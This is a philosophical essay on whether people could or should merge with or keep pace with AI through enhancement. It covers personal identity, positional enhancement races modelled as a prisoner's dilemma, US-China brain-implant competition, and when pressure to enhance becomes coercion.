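The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that merging with AI might kill the person who does it, even if it happens slowly. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, then years later another to connect her to the internet, and then more and more enhancements. Schneider suspects that at some point the enhanced person may no longer be the same person. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary product of 2045 called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

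Whether the customer survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries. The mathematician's implant adds an AI to her brain without removing anything, and under some theories that difference from Merge matters.

| Theory | What a person is | Replacing the brain bit by bit | Adding an AI to an intact brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Her brain and body | She dies at some point | She probably survives |
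| Psychological continuity | Her memories, beliefs and personality | She survives if they carry over | She survives unless the AI changes them too much |
| Narrative view | Her memories, joined by the story she makes of her life | She survives if she can still make the story | Doubtful if the AI makes it for her |
| Soul theory | A nonphysical mind | She survives if the soul stays | She survives if the soul stays |
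| No-self view | There is no lasting self | Nobody is there to survive or die | Nobody is there to survive or die |

Kurzweil and many other transhumanists hold a version of the psychological theory, on which a person is a pattern that could exist in different materials. Schneider (2008) argues against this view in *Future Minds* by imagining a patient who has 1% of her neurons replaced with artificial ones at each visit to the doctor. She is clearly still herself after one visit, but Schneider thinks that after a hundred only a replica is left, made entirely of new material. The patient must then have ceased to exist somewhere in between, yet no single visit seems to change her enough to end her existence. Schneider takes this to mean that something is wrong with the pattern view.

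The argument also works in reverse. If no single visit can end the patient's life, she survives all of them. Kurzweil notes that even neurons replace their molecules within about a month, and nobody thinks that kills anyone. Schneider's conclusion therefore depends on her claim that the patient ends up as a replica. She supports it by comparing the patient to a copy built from a scan. Such a copy can't be the original because the original might still be alive, but gradual replacement never produces two people at once.

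In an extract from her later book, published in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider considers repairing the pattern view by requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. A copy would fail this test, but the patient whose neurons the doctor replaces a few at a time would pass. Merge might fail, since it moves the mind to distant computers. The added requirement doesn't help anyone who thinks a person is her brain, a view that Schneider rightly says nobody has ruled out.

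Schneider wrote in the Financial Times, according to Futurism, that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind". Her arguments show that a gradual merger might end someone's life and that an experiment may never settle whether it has. Turner and Schneider think researchers could learn whether artificial parts support consciousness by using them to replace damaged tissue in the brain areas responsible for consciousness, then asking patients what had changed. Identity is harder to test, because a survivor and a replica would have the same memories and both would say they had survived.

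Turner and Schneider advise people to avoid enhancements that replace healthy brain tissue and to prefer those that support it, though they warn that even these could be too radical. They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Following this advice would lower the risk that the mathematician's implant ended her life. But even if she kept every neuron, she could still stop caring about her friends and her work.

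### Many small steps

Agar has to explain why people couldn't reach radical enhancement through a long series of moderate ones. Defenders of "weak transhumanism" propose this route. They accept Agar's objections, but think he has shown only that a sudden large change is bad for the person who undergoes it. Under their plan, each generation takes one moderate step, and the next grows up with the improved abilities as its norm and decides whether to take another. Eventually people would be far beyond today's human range, without anyone having gone through a large change.

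Each new child would still be born without the enhancements that earlier generations had added, and would need all of them at once. Weak transhumanists therefore add three rules:

1. Any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own starting level.
2. Scientists measure that starting level at the age of two or later.
3. Children receive some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, so that no later change is radical for them.

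The reasoning is that a toddler has hardly any settled values to lose. People also remember almost nothing from before their third birthday, so an early enhancement would take away few memories they would otherwise have kept.

Agar agrees that children born into a posthuman society would lose nothing, since they would never have had human concerns. But he adds that parents may still prefer human children, because a worthwhile relationship might be impossible with a child who found them "contemptibly primitive". He objects to gradual change by comparing it to dementia, which is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. The comparison is strong for one person who changes over many years, but it doesn't fit a plan in which the change happens between generations and nobody loses abilities or attachments.

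Humanity as a whole might still lose something. People today feel much less connected to *Homo erectus* than to their own ancestors, and enhanced descendants might feel just as distant from us. Weak transhumanists accept this loss in exchange for improvement. They also accept that some groups would refuse every step, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and would end up living beside people far more able than themselves. The proposed safeguards are a democratic decision before each step and a commitment to stop if the only available next step is radical.

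This is a good answer to Agar, but it is too slow to keep pace with AI. If a moderate step adds 15 IQ points and each generation takes 25 years, the gain of seven standard deviations that tsvibt wants would take seven steps, or 175 years. Steps twice as large would take about a century. The plan could work only if governments held AI back for far longer than anyone has proposed, and hardly anyone alive today would get more than one step.

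Faster steps would break the first rule. A company might sell an implant with a small upgrade every six months, each one moderate compared with the last. After ten years, the customer could be radically different from the person who bought it. Merging with AI would probably happen this way because AI models change so often. Weak transhumanism therefore does not support gradual merging within one adult's lifetime.

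### Where moderate enhancement ends

McBain complains that Agar doesn't make clear where moderate enhancement ends. Agar concedes that the boundary is vague, but thinks there are clear cases on either side of it. Enhancements that let people run a marathon in fifteen minutes or live for a thousand years would be radical. Similarly, nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but people can tell a heap from three grains.

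Some cases are hard to classify. The record for a standing vertical jump is about 5.4 feet, so a ten-foot jump is impossible for any unenhanced person, yet the ability to do it doesn't seem to threaten anybody's humanity. Signs that an enhancement is radical include doubts about the person's moral status, a large change in what can harm her, and a loss of mutual understanding between her and unenhanced people. None of these signs is decisive on its own. For example, someone who could run at 100 miles an hour would be radically enhanced but would have the same moral status as before.

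Schneider finds the same difficulty in judging whether a person survives a change. A person would probably survive losing a few bad chess habits but not losing every memory of childhood. She isn't sure about the cases in between, such as erasing a bad relationship, adding a memory chip for law school or gaining a bat's echolocation. She points out that reaching superhuman intelligence may involve many such cases.

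The vague boundary between moderate and radical enhancement hardly affects the dilemma for someone who wants to match AI, because she would have to go well past any reasonable boundary. It matters more for someone who wants to supervise AI. An implant that flagged the mathematician's likely errors might be moderate, while one that selected problems for her to work on might not be. One useful test would be whether she could explain the implant's results to colleagues who didn't have one. This is close to Agar's concern about whether people can still share in what the enhanced person does. But few mathematicians can follow the hardest proofs even now, so the test would show differences of degree rather than a sharp line.

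### Emergencies

Danaher suggested to Agar that a risk to someone's identity might be worth taking if radical enhancement were the only way to avoid death. Agar agrees that it can be reasonable to accept a risk of death to avoid a greater one, as when a passenger jumps out of a car heading for a cliff. If parents had to have posthuman children to avoid the apocalypse, he would tell them to "go for it". He adds that people could still reasonably prefer to survive as moderately enhanced humans.

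Advocates of merging could say that AI is the cliff. Let *d* be the chance that AI kills a person if she doesn't merge, *d′* the chance that it kills her if she does, and *m* the chance that the merger itself ends her existence. Merging improves her odds of survival only if

(1 − m) × (1 − d′) > 1 − d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging with AI would halve a person's risk from AI, from 20% to 10%. She should then merge only if the risk from the merger itself is below about 11%. Any particular figure for that risk is hard to defend because theories of personal identity are so unsettled.

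The bigger problem with the comparison is that a passenger who jumps gets away from the car, while someone who merges still lives in the same world as the AI. One person's implant would do little to stop a hostile system, so *d′* would be about the same as *d*. If they are equal, merging lowers her chance of survival however small *m* is. The case for merging in an emergency therefore depends on the claim that merging makes AI safe, which requires an AI that is already safe.

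Agar's concession gives more support to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, in which enhanced people would work out how to make AI safe for everyone. If that required children with minds far beyond the human range, and nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, Agar would apparently approve. But the plan begins with a halt to AI development, and while the halt lasted, the situation would be less urgent and there would be more time to look for a less drastic solution.

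Much of the popular case for merging with AI is about fears other than death. Musk has said he doesn't want to be a house cat, and many workers fear for their jobs. Agar conceded only that people may risk death to escape a greater risk of death, which doesn't cover irrelevance or unemployment. Someone might still find life as a house cat so bad that she would rather risk death. Agar couldn't easily call her irrational, since his argument is based on what people value now. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, even argues that people may need enhancement to keep the values they have.

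People can also create the emergency themselves. If unenhanced people were in danger mainly from those who had already merged, each new merger would give the rest a stronger reason to follow, even if they would all have preferred to stay as they were.

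## How a race to enhance works

Everyone can end up enhancing themselves even though each person would have preferred that nobody did. This is most likely when an enhancement helps a person mainly by putting them ahead of others.

### Positional and absolute benefits

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. If a drug raised every medical school applicant's exam score by ten points, a school that takes the hundred best applicants would admit the same hundred people, and all the applicants would have paid for the drug. An absolute benefit doesn't depend on what others have. A man who stops forgetting his grandchildren's names is better off even if everyone else's memory improves as much as his.

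Most enhancements would bring both kinds of benefit. A better memory might help a student beat her classmates in an exam and let her keep track of the characters in a long novel. According to Sparrow, the balance depends partly on what the person wants. Even a longer life has a positional side, because someone who lives to 150 can finish projects that others don't have time to start.

### Two accountants and one promotion

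Clara and Ruth are equally good accountants at the same firm, and both want the same promotion. Each could take an enhancement that would make her better at the job than an unenhanced rival but do nothing else for her. Suppose life without the promotion is worth 1 to each of them, the promotion adds 4, and the enhancement's price and side effects together subtract 1. While they are equally able, each has an even chance of the promotion, and that chance is worth 2.

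If both decline, each can expect 1 + 2 = 3. If only Clara enhances herself, she gets the promotion and ends up with 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, while Ruth has 1. If both enhance themselves, their chances are even again and each can expect 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The table lists Clara's number first.

| | Ruth declines | Ruth enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Clara declines | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Clara enhances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ruth declines, Clara gets 4 by enhancing and 3 by declining. If Ruth enhances, Clara gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by declining. Clara therefore does better by enhancing, whatever Ruth does, and the same is true for Ruth. So both enhance, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if both declined. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain wouldn't help much, because each of them would gain by secretly breaking it.

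Now suppose the enhancement also helps them sleep better, which is worth 1.5 to each of them whoever gets the promotion. If both take it, each can expect 3.5, compared with 3 if both decline. If only one takes it, she can expect 5.5 and the other still gets 1. They compete as hard as before, but the competition no longer leaves them both worse off.

More generally, let *a* be the absolute benefit, *c* the cost and *P* the value of the prize. Enhancement pays for each person separately if *a* + *P*/2 is more than *c*, but it pays for the two of them together only if *a* is more than *c*. They are in the trap when

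a < c < a + P/2

A bigger prize makes the trap occur in more cases. An absolute benefit larger than the cost removes the trap, but only for people who are willing to enhance themselves. If Ruth's religion forbids enhancement, she drops from 3 to 1 as soon as Clara enhances herself, however well Clara sleeps.

### When a machine takes the prize

Suppose the firm buys an AI that does the senior job better than either accountant could, even with enhancement. Neither will get the promotion, so the race for it stops. If the enhancement doesn't improve sleep, an accountant who declines it has 1 and one who takes it has 0, so neither has any reason to take it. If it does improve sleep, each can take it and have 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, and neither is worse off because of the other's choice.

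The accountants have escaped the trap, but they are no better off. When both enhanced themselves to no advantage, each could expect 2, and now each has 1 unless the enhancement is good in itself. The race would be most intense just before this, while only an enhanced accountant can still beat the AI, but that period might last only months at the rate AI's costs have been falling.

The race could also move to goods that AI can't take, such as a human chess title, a seat in parliament, the love of a particular person, and jobs that the law reserves for people. If AI does most other work, more people will compete for what remains, which makes the trap worse. If four equally able candidates compete for a prize worth 4, each has a one-in-four chance, worth 1. If all four pay 1 to enhance themselves, they spend the prize's full value between them, and on average each is no better off than if there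 had been no prize. If a fifth candidate joined and also paid, each chance would be worth only 0.8, less than the 1 it cost, so one of them would do better to drop out.

Some of these goods may go to people who stay out of the race. Sports bodies ban performance-enhancing drugs, and voters who want a human judge might not want one whose judgments come from an implant. Where people want a role filled by a human because they value that the person is human, someone with a large enhancement could lose the job.

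### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

The accountants face their choice only once. In 2015 Sparrow asked what would happen if enhancements to people's bodies and brains were like phones, with a better version always coming soon. He argued that absolute benefits might then not be enough to remove the trap.

He assumes that significant enhancement becomes possible and then improves about as fast as consumer electronics. An enhancement would look clunky after five years and might have stopped working after ten. He thinks supporters of enhancement have to assume rapid progress too, since present technology can't deliver what they describe. If progress were as slow as in psychiatry, where large improvements take decades, people could enjoy an enhancement for thirty or forty years before younger rivals overtook them, which is close to how careers go now. He sets aside the possibility of near-infinite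 progress, which some futurists infer from the trend in computer chips. He suggests that a philosopher born during the long peace of Ming dynasty China could have predicted an end to war by the same reasoning.

People can update some enhancements by switching to a better drug or buying a new exoskeleton. But parents can choose or edit an embryo only once, and the child gets no direct benefit from later improvements in the method. An implant may work best in a brain that is still developing, as cochlear implants do in deaf children. Surgery on an adult can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a later model would need. Money is another limit, because a government that wanted to keep everybody near the state of the art would have to pay to re-enhance its whole population every few years.

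Sparrow divides the harms into objective and subjective ones. The objective harms are to people's work and their relations with others, whatever they feel about them. Most people are now near the height of their powers for perhaps twenty or thirty years. In an enhanced rat race, that period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, and they would have to work furiously to make the most of it. People born only a few years apart could differ greatly in ability and might struggle to understand one another. Some would be worse off than if they had never enhanced themselves. A woman whose implant connected her to the internet might never have learned to read, and if the manufacturer went out of business, she would lose the connection and still be unable to read.

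The subjective harms come from comparison. One is regret, because people could have had a better enhancement if they had waited another year. Another is the loss of status as younger and more capable people arrive. Longer lives would make both worse, since people would spend more years behind others.

A race to enhance can happen even if nobody wants to win. A man might enhance his memory just because he likes remembering things, and still have to compete for work at forty with people whose memories are far better. This is how the argument answers the point that enhancement has absolute benefits.

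One weakness in the argument is that for everybody who is behind, somebody else is ahead. Sparrow accepts that a person with an old enhancement would still outperform people with older ones. The race therefore makes people worse off overall only if they dislike being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, or if two or three good years are too few to build a career on. Sparrow cites some evidence for the first in his later article, and the second seems likely in any job that takes ten years to learn.

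He concludes that it could be rational for each person to take such enhancements if they were on sale, and rational for the same person to prefer that nobody could buy them. He doesn't claim that this holds for every enhancement. It depends on four conditions:

1. The enhancements improve quickly and keep improving.
2. People can't update the ones they already have.
3. The positional losses outweigh the absolute gains.
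4. People still have to compete for important goods.

### Parents and children

Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, described a similar race between parents in his 2003 book *Enough*. He expected enhancements to get better every few years, so that young people would outclass those only three or four years older. In a 2004 review, Chessa found the worry familiar but McKibben's account of it unusually vivid. Gessert, who reviewed the book for the art journal *Leonardo*, quotes McKibben's prediction that once the game starts "there won't be moral decisions, only strategic ones". Clara's choice is strategic in this way, since she has to think about what Ruth will do and hardly considers whether enhancement is good or bad.

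McKibben gave a simpler example in a conversation included in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Climate Crisis, Designer Babies, Our Common Future* (2019). A couple spend $5,000 on upgrades for their first child. A few years later the same money buys much more for their second, so the older child is an outdated model, an "iPhone 6".

McKibben's forecast is only as reliable as its sources, which Gessert points out include predictions by enthusiasts. One of them, the biologist Lee Silver, guessed that by 2350 a tenth of the population might be genetically enhanced and control everything. McKibben doesn't think any of this is inevitable. In *Design-a-kid* (2003), he places his hope in people's ability to choose not to do something they could do. The game suggests that people have to make this choice together, because if Clara restrains herself and Ruth doesn't, Clara loses the promotion.

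Sparrow (2019) applies his argument to gene editing in *Yesterday's Child*. He doubts that progress will be fast, but assumes it for the sake of argument because the people he criticizes rely on it. If enhancements improve every year, a child conceived in 2035 will have much better ones than a child conceived in 2030, but worse ones than a child conceived in 2040. Parents then have no good year to conceive, because waiting would always get their child better enhancements.

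He thinks many such children would get used to it, as people get used to most things they can't change. But as they grew older they would meet more and more people with better genes, and research suggests that people mind being below others more than they enjoy being above them. Parents who had tried to give their child the best would find that, by their own standards, the child ranked below younger schoolmates. Employers would want each group of young adults for a few years and then turn to the next.

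Sparrow's further concern doesn't depend on how anybody feels. Habermas had argued that genetic design blurs the line between people, who are born, and products, which are made. Sparrow adds that obsolescence is a feature of products. It differs from ageing, which happens to everyone in the same way, and from having outdated skills, because people can retrain. An obsolete gene is one that somebody chose as the best available but that nobody would choose now. Unenhanced people's genes would become obsolete too, even if only a few families used the technology.

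He reaches no overall verdict, and admits that there is something quixotic about objecting to a technology because it will get better. His claim about products is the least convincing part of his argument. Riddle and Butler, two of the commentators on his article, replied that a thing becomes obsolete relative to some purpose it serves, and a person as such doesn't have one. That seems right, but an employer does have a purpose for the people he hires, so the reply doesn't refute the rest of the argument.

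### Whether the conditions hold

An enhancement race requires rapid improvement, and this is the condition that today's evidence contradicts most clearly. Estimates of the gain from embryo selection have risen by only about 4 IQ points in ten years. At that rate, a child conceived five years later would gain about 2 more points on average, too little for anyone to notice. The record for cursor control with brain implants has also risen slowly. Some commentaries, including Schaefer's *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), question whether gene editing will advance quickly. Germline engineering could in theory add 50 points at once, but nobody can do it yet. If it became possible and then kept improving, Sparrow's warning would become urgent.

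The condition about updating holds for embryos. It holds partly for implants, since a company can send out new decoding software overnight but has to operate again to replace the electrodes.

These conditions make it difficult for people to match AI. If enhancement keeps improving slowly, there will be no enhanced rat race, but nobody will keep pace with AI either. If it improved as fast as AI does, customers would become out of date much sooner than Sparrow imagined, unless they could update everything. The AI would be the easiest part of a merged mind to update, so they would face dilution again.

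### Longer lives and cleverer neighbours

*Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* (Savulescu, 2019) answers Sparrow with the example of a longer life. Suppose people live to 80, gene editing could double this to 160, and embryos edited ten years later would live to 320. Savulescu says he would be furious if a government had denied him another 80 good years to spare him from envying people with 240 more. A hundred years ago the normal lifespan was about 50, and he doubts Sparrow would have wanted it to stay there.

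He also proposes a ban on freezing embryos for long periods, as a remedy for regret. If a clinic could keep an embryo frozen for ten years, a man who lived to 160 could complain that he would have lived to 320 if the same embryo had been edited later. Under the ban, parents who waited would use a different egg and sperm and have a different child. The man could not complain that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed if his parents had waited.

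Savulescu is convincing about lifespan, which is mostly an absolute benefit, but less so about jobs. He traces much of the problem to envy, which he thinks education or even drugs might reduce, but an employer can prefer workers with newer enhancements without envying anyone. His broader reply is that societies can choose how to treat people whose enhancements are out of date and how to share out the new ones. They can, but that requires people to choose together, and the accountants made a worse choice because they couldn't.

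Other philosophers argue that people gain from living among cleverer neighbours, a point Bostrom and Sandberg made about intelligence in 2009. Allen Buchanan compares enhancement with technologies such as telephones, which are worth more to each user when others have them too, and Sparrow takes this seriously as an objection. To include this benefit in the game, suppose each woman's enhancement is also worth *s* to the other, perhaps because an enhanced Ruth spots a mistake that would have ruined Clara's pension. If both enhance, each gets 2 + *s*, which is more than the 3 she would get if neither did, provided *s* is above 1. If only Ruth enhances, Clara gets 1 + *s*, which is more than 3 only if *s* is above 2, the value of the even chance of promotion she has lost.

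So the argument works if the benefits to others are large compared with the prizes at stake. They plainly are when a doctor cures a common disease, but they may be close to zero when a candidate does better in an interview.

Sparrow replies that people with different generations of enhancement may not be able to benefit much from one another. Adults playing bridge can fairly leave out a small child, because the game stops working if she plays. People with new enhancements might leave out those with old ones for the same reason. He also notes that rising incomes in rich countries don't seem to have made people correspondingly happier, though he grants that researchers dispute this.

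AI weakens the argument that people benefit from having cleverer neighbours, a point neither side discussed. The argument's best examples are discoveries, and AI now makes a growing share of those. If an AI finds a cure for a disease, a cleverer neighbour adds less. The argument should hold up better for things people want to do for themselves, such as voting or serving on a jury, where one careful person can improve the result for everyone.

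### AI as the nearer cause

In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, his 2019 reply to *Yesterday's Child*, Danaher agrees that rapid obsolescence would be a problem. But he finds it odd to worry about gene editing when AI and robots are a much more immediate cause. By then they had already replaced people in much of farming, manufacturing and routine office work, and were starting to do so in medicine, law, science and the arts. Events since have supported him, as AI now does work that was only a possibility when he wrote, and no child from an embryo chosen for intelligence is old enough to go to school.

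He considers whether people could use enhancement to stay competitive with machines, an idea he defended in 2016, and thinks it unlikely to work. In his judgment, enhancement technologies in 2019 were basic and weren't improving quickly, and the measurements since then give little reason to change that view.

Danaher would rather change what people value each other for. If a life matters mainly for what it produces, any machine that produces more puts that life's worth in doubt. He thinks this is a bad way to value people anyway, and that obsolescence could push societies towards caring more about relationships, play and personal fulfilment. In the example of the accountants, he wants people to care less about the promotion and to make the 1 that everybody has without it worth more.

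Sparrow might answer that the wish to enhance people is a sign of valuing them for their output. Danaher agrees that this is often true but not that it has to be. People could enhance their capacity for playfulness or for living in the present, and some writers already describe psychedelic drugs as doing this. Such an enhancement would be almost entirely an absolute benefit, so it wouldn't start a race.

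The weak point in his proposal is that people whose work nobody will pay for would still need an income, even if people stopped judging each other by their work. Danaher doesn't explain in his short reply where that income would come from. Until somebody settles that, people will have good reason to compete for the remaining jobs.

### Competition between states

States could fall into the same trap as Clara and Ruth. Reason's *Nietzschean Endgame* describes how it might begin. If the Americans and the Germans decided against enhancement, the Chinese would go ahead, and the United States would then face pressure to follow.

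China has come closest to this, though in medicine. In July 2025 its government issued a national strategy for brain-computer interfaces, which named them a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G and set goals for 2030. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted interface for commercial use, a device that helps people with spinal cord injuries move their hands. Ruberry's *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (2026) describes a series of approvals this year as a bid to compete with Neuralink. In November the industry ministry announced a new working group on technical standards, according to The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026). The same week, American regulators were reported to have allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval, in people with ALS.

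The American government has behaved less like a competitor. The fullest account is *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up. It describes six federal bodies that fund or regulate the field without a shared plan. Funding for the main federal brain research programme has fallen by about half in three years, and its authorization expires in 2027. New treatments for neurological conditions take an average of 11.1 years to win approval.

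NSCEB wants Congress to respond with a national coordination office, faster trials and a clearer route to payment by public insurers. Most of these proposals come from the commission's earlier reports on biotechnology in general, so the Chinese programme is partly a new argument for things the commission already wanted, though that doesn't make them bad ideas. Bettelheim (2026), in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, quotes the commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, as saying that China is moving such technologies "faster than the United States can".

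This competition is over medical devices, and most of its benefits are absolute. When a Chinese patient regains the use of her hand, no American patient is worse off, and either country could eventually buy the other's implant. Market share and brain data are more positional, since the company with the most recordings can build the best decoder. If each government spends more because the other does, patients in both countries will probably gain, as Clara and Ruth did when the enhancement also improved their sleep.

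Military enhancement would be different, because enhancing soldiers is useful mainly if it gives them an advantage over their opponents. The public evidence on military enhancement is much thinner. Open Forum's *Mind wars* interprets the place of brain interfaces in China's latest five-year plan as a sign that the brain is becoming a domain of strategic competition, but an entry in an industrial plan is weak evidence of a weapons programme. AFCEA, an association for military communications, discusses a paper by Elsa Kania on how the Chinese army hopes to draw on civilian brain science, AI and biotechnology, but hoping to use this research is some way from equipping soldiers with it.

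DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded brain interfaces for two decades. In January, *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reported scientists' concern that AI's ability to monitor soldiers' mental states may advance faster than protections for the data. Monitoring may help a commander decide who needs rest, but it doesn't make soldiers more capable. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a primer on military neurotechnology, *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025).

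The most common example is a soldier who controls a swarm of drones by thought. NSCEB says only that countries "could" do this, and Bettelheim places it in the longer term. Present implants would make an army's best drone pilots slower, since the fastest healthy players still beat the best implant user by a wide margin. Many implants also fail after about a year.

AI may also provide this advantage before enhanced people can. A pilot who chooses about ten bits' worth of commands a second can't steer hundreds of drones one by one, even through an implant, so the drones have to do most of the flying themselves. Once they can, a government that wants a better swarm would gain more from improving the software than from surgery on the pilot.

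The documented record for 2025 and 2026 therefore shows a real contest between China and the United States over medical implants, but little more than talk of a race to enhance healthy people. China has a plan for implants, while the United States relies mostly on companies. Talk of a race can still matter, because in this kind of game each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Almost any enhancement can reach the market as a treatment, so if the implants that both countries are developing for patients ever outperformed healthy hands, they would be the obvious ones to offer soldiers.

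## Pressure on people who decline

An accountant whose religion forbids enhancement is at a disadvantage as soon as a rival is enhanced, even though nobody has asked her to do anything. Other people can also order her to enhance herself, make enhancement a condition of her job, or redesign the services she relies on around enhanced people. All of these pressures have precedents involving drugs, vaccines, implants and phones.

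### Orders

American fighter pilots have for decades used "go pills", small doses of dextroamphetamine that keep a tired pilot awake on a long mission. The pills are a borderline case of enhancement because they hold performance near its usual level, but few people can normally stay sharp all night in a cockpit.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force anonymously surveyed the fighter pilots it had deployed, and 464 of them (about 43%) replied, according to a summary on the Pentagon's declassified archive, GulfLINK (1996). During the combat phase, 57% of respondents had taken go pills at least once. The share ranged from 3% to 96% across units, and units with long patrols used the most.

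The U.S. Navy describes one of these Air Force squadrons in a guide to keeping aircrew alert. Its commander required every pilot to carry the pills on every flight but let each pilot decide whether to take them. He took none in the war zone, and said the drug's availability had not led him to give the squadron more work. But the squadron had the fewest pilots of any F-15 squadron there and flew the most hours, and several members insisted they couldn't have kept this up without the pills. A pilot who refused them would still have had to fly the same schedule.

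In 2002 two American pilots who had taken stay-awake pills mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four and injuring eight. When the Air Force had to explain its policy, a colonel said that no pilot had to take the pills along. "Is it advisable? Sure," he added, as quoted in *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003). Navy pilots also had permission to use them, but had done so only three times in two years, according to Military.com's *Navy* (2003). Different missions may explain part of that gap, and so may commanders' attitudes, because advice from someone who decides a pilot's next posting is hard to ignore.

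Vaccines are a clearer case of compulsion, since soldiers have been ordered to take them. The American military began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998 and punished hundreds of service members who refused. Orders to enhance may also become easier to defend, because lack of sleep impairs soldiers' moral judgment. Chatham House asks whether armies are ethically obliged to enhance exhausted troops. If they are, a soldier who declines could be endangering civilians as well as himself.

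### Conditions of a job

A civilian can resign, so the most she can lose by refusing an employer's demand is her job. Many hospitals won't employ a nurse who refuses certain vaccines. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the federal government require COVID-19 vaccination, with medical and religious exemptions, for staff at hospitals that take federal money.

People usually defend such rules on the grounds that they protect patients, which wouldn't justify requiring an implant that only made a clerk faster. Some American states have banned employers from requiring implanted microchips, though they did so before many employers had shown interest.

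Employers can also discourage enhancement, and how much pressure they apply depends on their needs as much as on the drug. Stimulants are advisable in an Air Force pilot's job, but civil aviation doesn't endorse them. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, the difference arises because cancelling a military mission can endanger troops on the ground, and because airlines often lack the medical supervision the drugs need.

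### Competition and redesign

Some healthy students take methylphenidate to do better in exams, though *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* notes that researchers disagree about whether it helps them. A student who thinks her classmates are gaining from it will feel pressure to take it even if they aren't. In a 2008 online poll by the journal *Nature*, a third of about 1,400 respondents said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their children if other children at school were taking them. Readers chose whether to answer, so the figure may not hold for parents in general.

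Declining an enhancement can also leave people worse off because their surroundings change. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) reports that surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly. Most doctors consider them a treatment, but many Deaf people who use sign language see themselves as a linguistic community with nothing to treat. In 1991 the American National Association of the Deaf criticized the approval of the implants for children, though by 2000 it had accepted them as one option among several. Part of the worry is that the signing community could shrink. A deaf man who declines the implant hears no less than before, but if most deaf children receive one, there may be fewer signing schools, interpreters and people for him to talk to.

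Public services can have a similar effect without surgery. Denmark has sent official letters electronically by default since 2014, though people who can't manage this may apply for an exemption. The government did this because it was cheaper to design the service around people with computers, not to punish those without them. Refusing a technology usually becomes difficult in this way.

### When pressure becomes coercion

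Coercion matters morally because it can invalidate consent and excuse what someone does. If a robber says "your money or your life", the victim who hands over the money hasn't given it away. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce, not circumstances. Competitive pressure therefore isn't coercion under the usual definition, because nobody issues a threat.

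In practice, though, somebody often does make a demand, such as a manager who sets a target. Someone makes a threat if he proposes to leave a person worse off than some baseline for refusing, and an offer if he proposes to leave her better off for complying. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen.

Nozick illustrated the difference with the example of a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner says he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is a normal day, but a threat if the baseline is how people should be treated. Nozick thought we should use the baseline that the person himself prefers, so the slave has received a threat.

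The philosopher Alan Wertheimer required two things for coercion. The proposal has to be wrong, usually because it would leave the victim with less than he is entitled to. The victim also has to be morally entitled to give in, given what he is told to do and what he would suffer if he refused. Someone who damages a car to save his arm can plead coercion, but someone who kills a stranger to keep his flowerbed from being trampled can't.

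### An office where the target rises

Suppose an insurance firm has 20 claims assessors who must each settle 40 claims a day. Fifteen of them get a brain implant that lets them settle 60. (No such implant exists.) The manager raises the target to 55 and says she will dismiss anyone who stays below it for six months. Ines, who doesn't want the operation, settles 42.

Ines's colleagues haven't coerced her, because they made a choice for themselves and proposed nothing to her. Her manager did make a proposal, and it is a threat compared with the normal course of events, in which Ines could expect to keep her job by settling 40 claims. Under Nozick's 1969 rule, that comparison is enough because she prefers the old arrangement.

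This seems too quick, given an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that appears in *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The manager could say she is doing the same, since she used to buy 40 claims for a day's pay and now wants 55.

Wertheimer's test leads to a better argument because it depends on what the firm owes Ines. The case against calling this coercion is that firms have always raised targets when tools improved, and Kiener treats "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" as a legitimate demand. The manager has also asked for claims, not surgery, and would presumably be satisfied if Ines reached 55 with better software.

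The argument that Ines is being coerced is that she can't reach 55 without an implant. If nobody can, and the manager knows it, setting the target amounts to demanding brain surgery, which few people think an employer may do outright. Kiener describes similar cases of blackmail. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the criminal joins a medical trial is not, because the two have no proper connection. Likewise, dismissing Ines for slow work may be legitimate and still be an improper way to get her to accept a brain implant.

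I'd-rather-not answers aside, both verdicts can be right about different offices.

If the manager chose 55 to push the last five people into surgery, she has coerced them. But if she chose it because rival insurers had cut their prices and the firm would otherwise close, she looks more like Frankfurt's merchant. An employer who wanted to avoid coercion could pay by the claim instead. Ines would then earn 70% of what an implanted colleague earned, a real loss, but one caused by competition.

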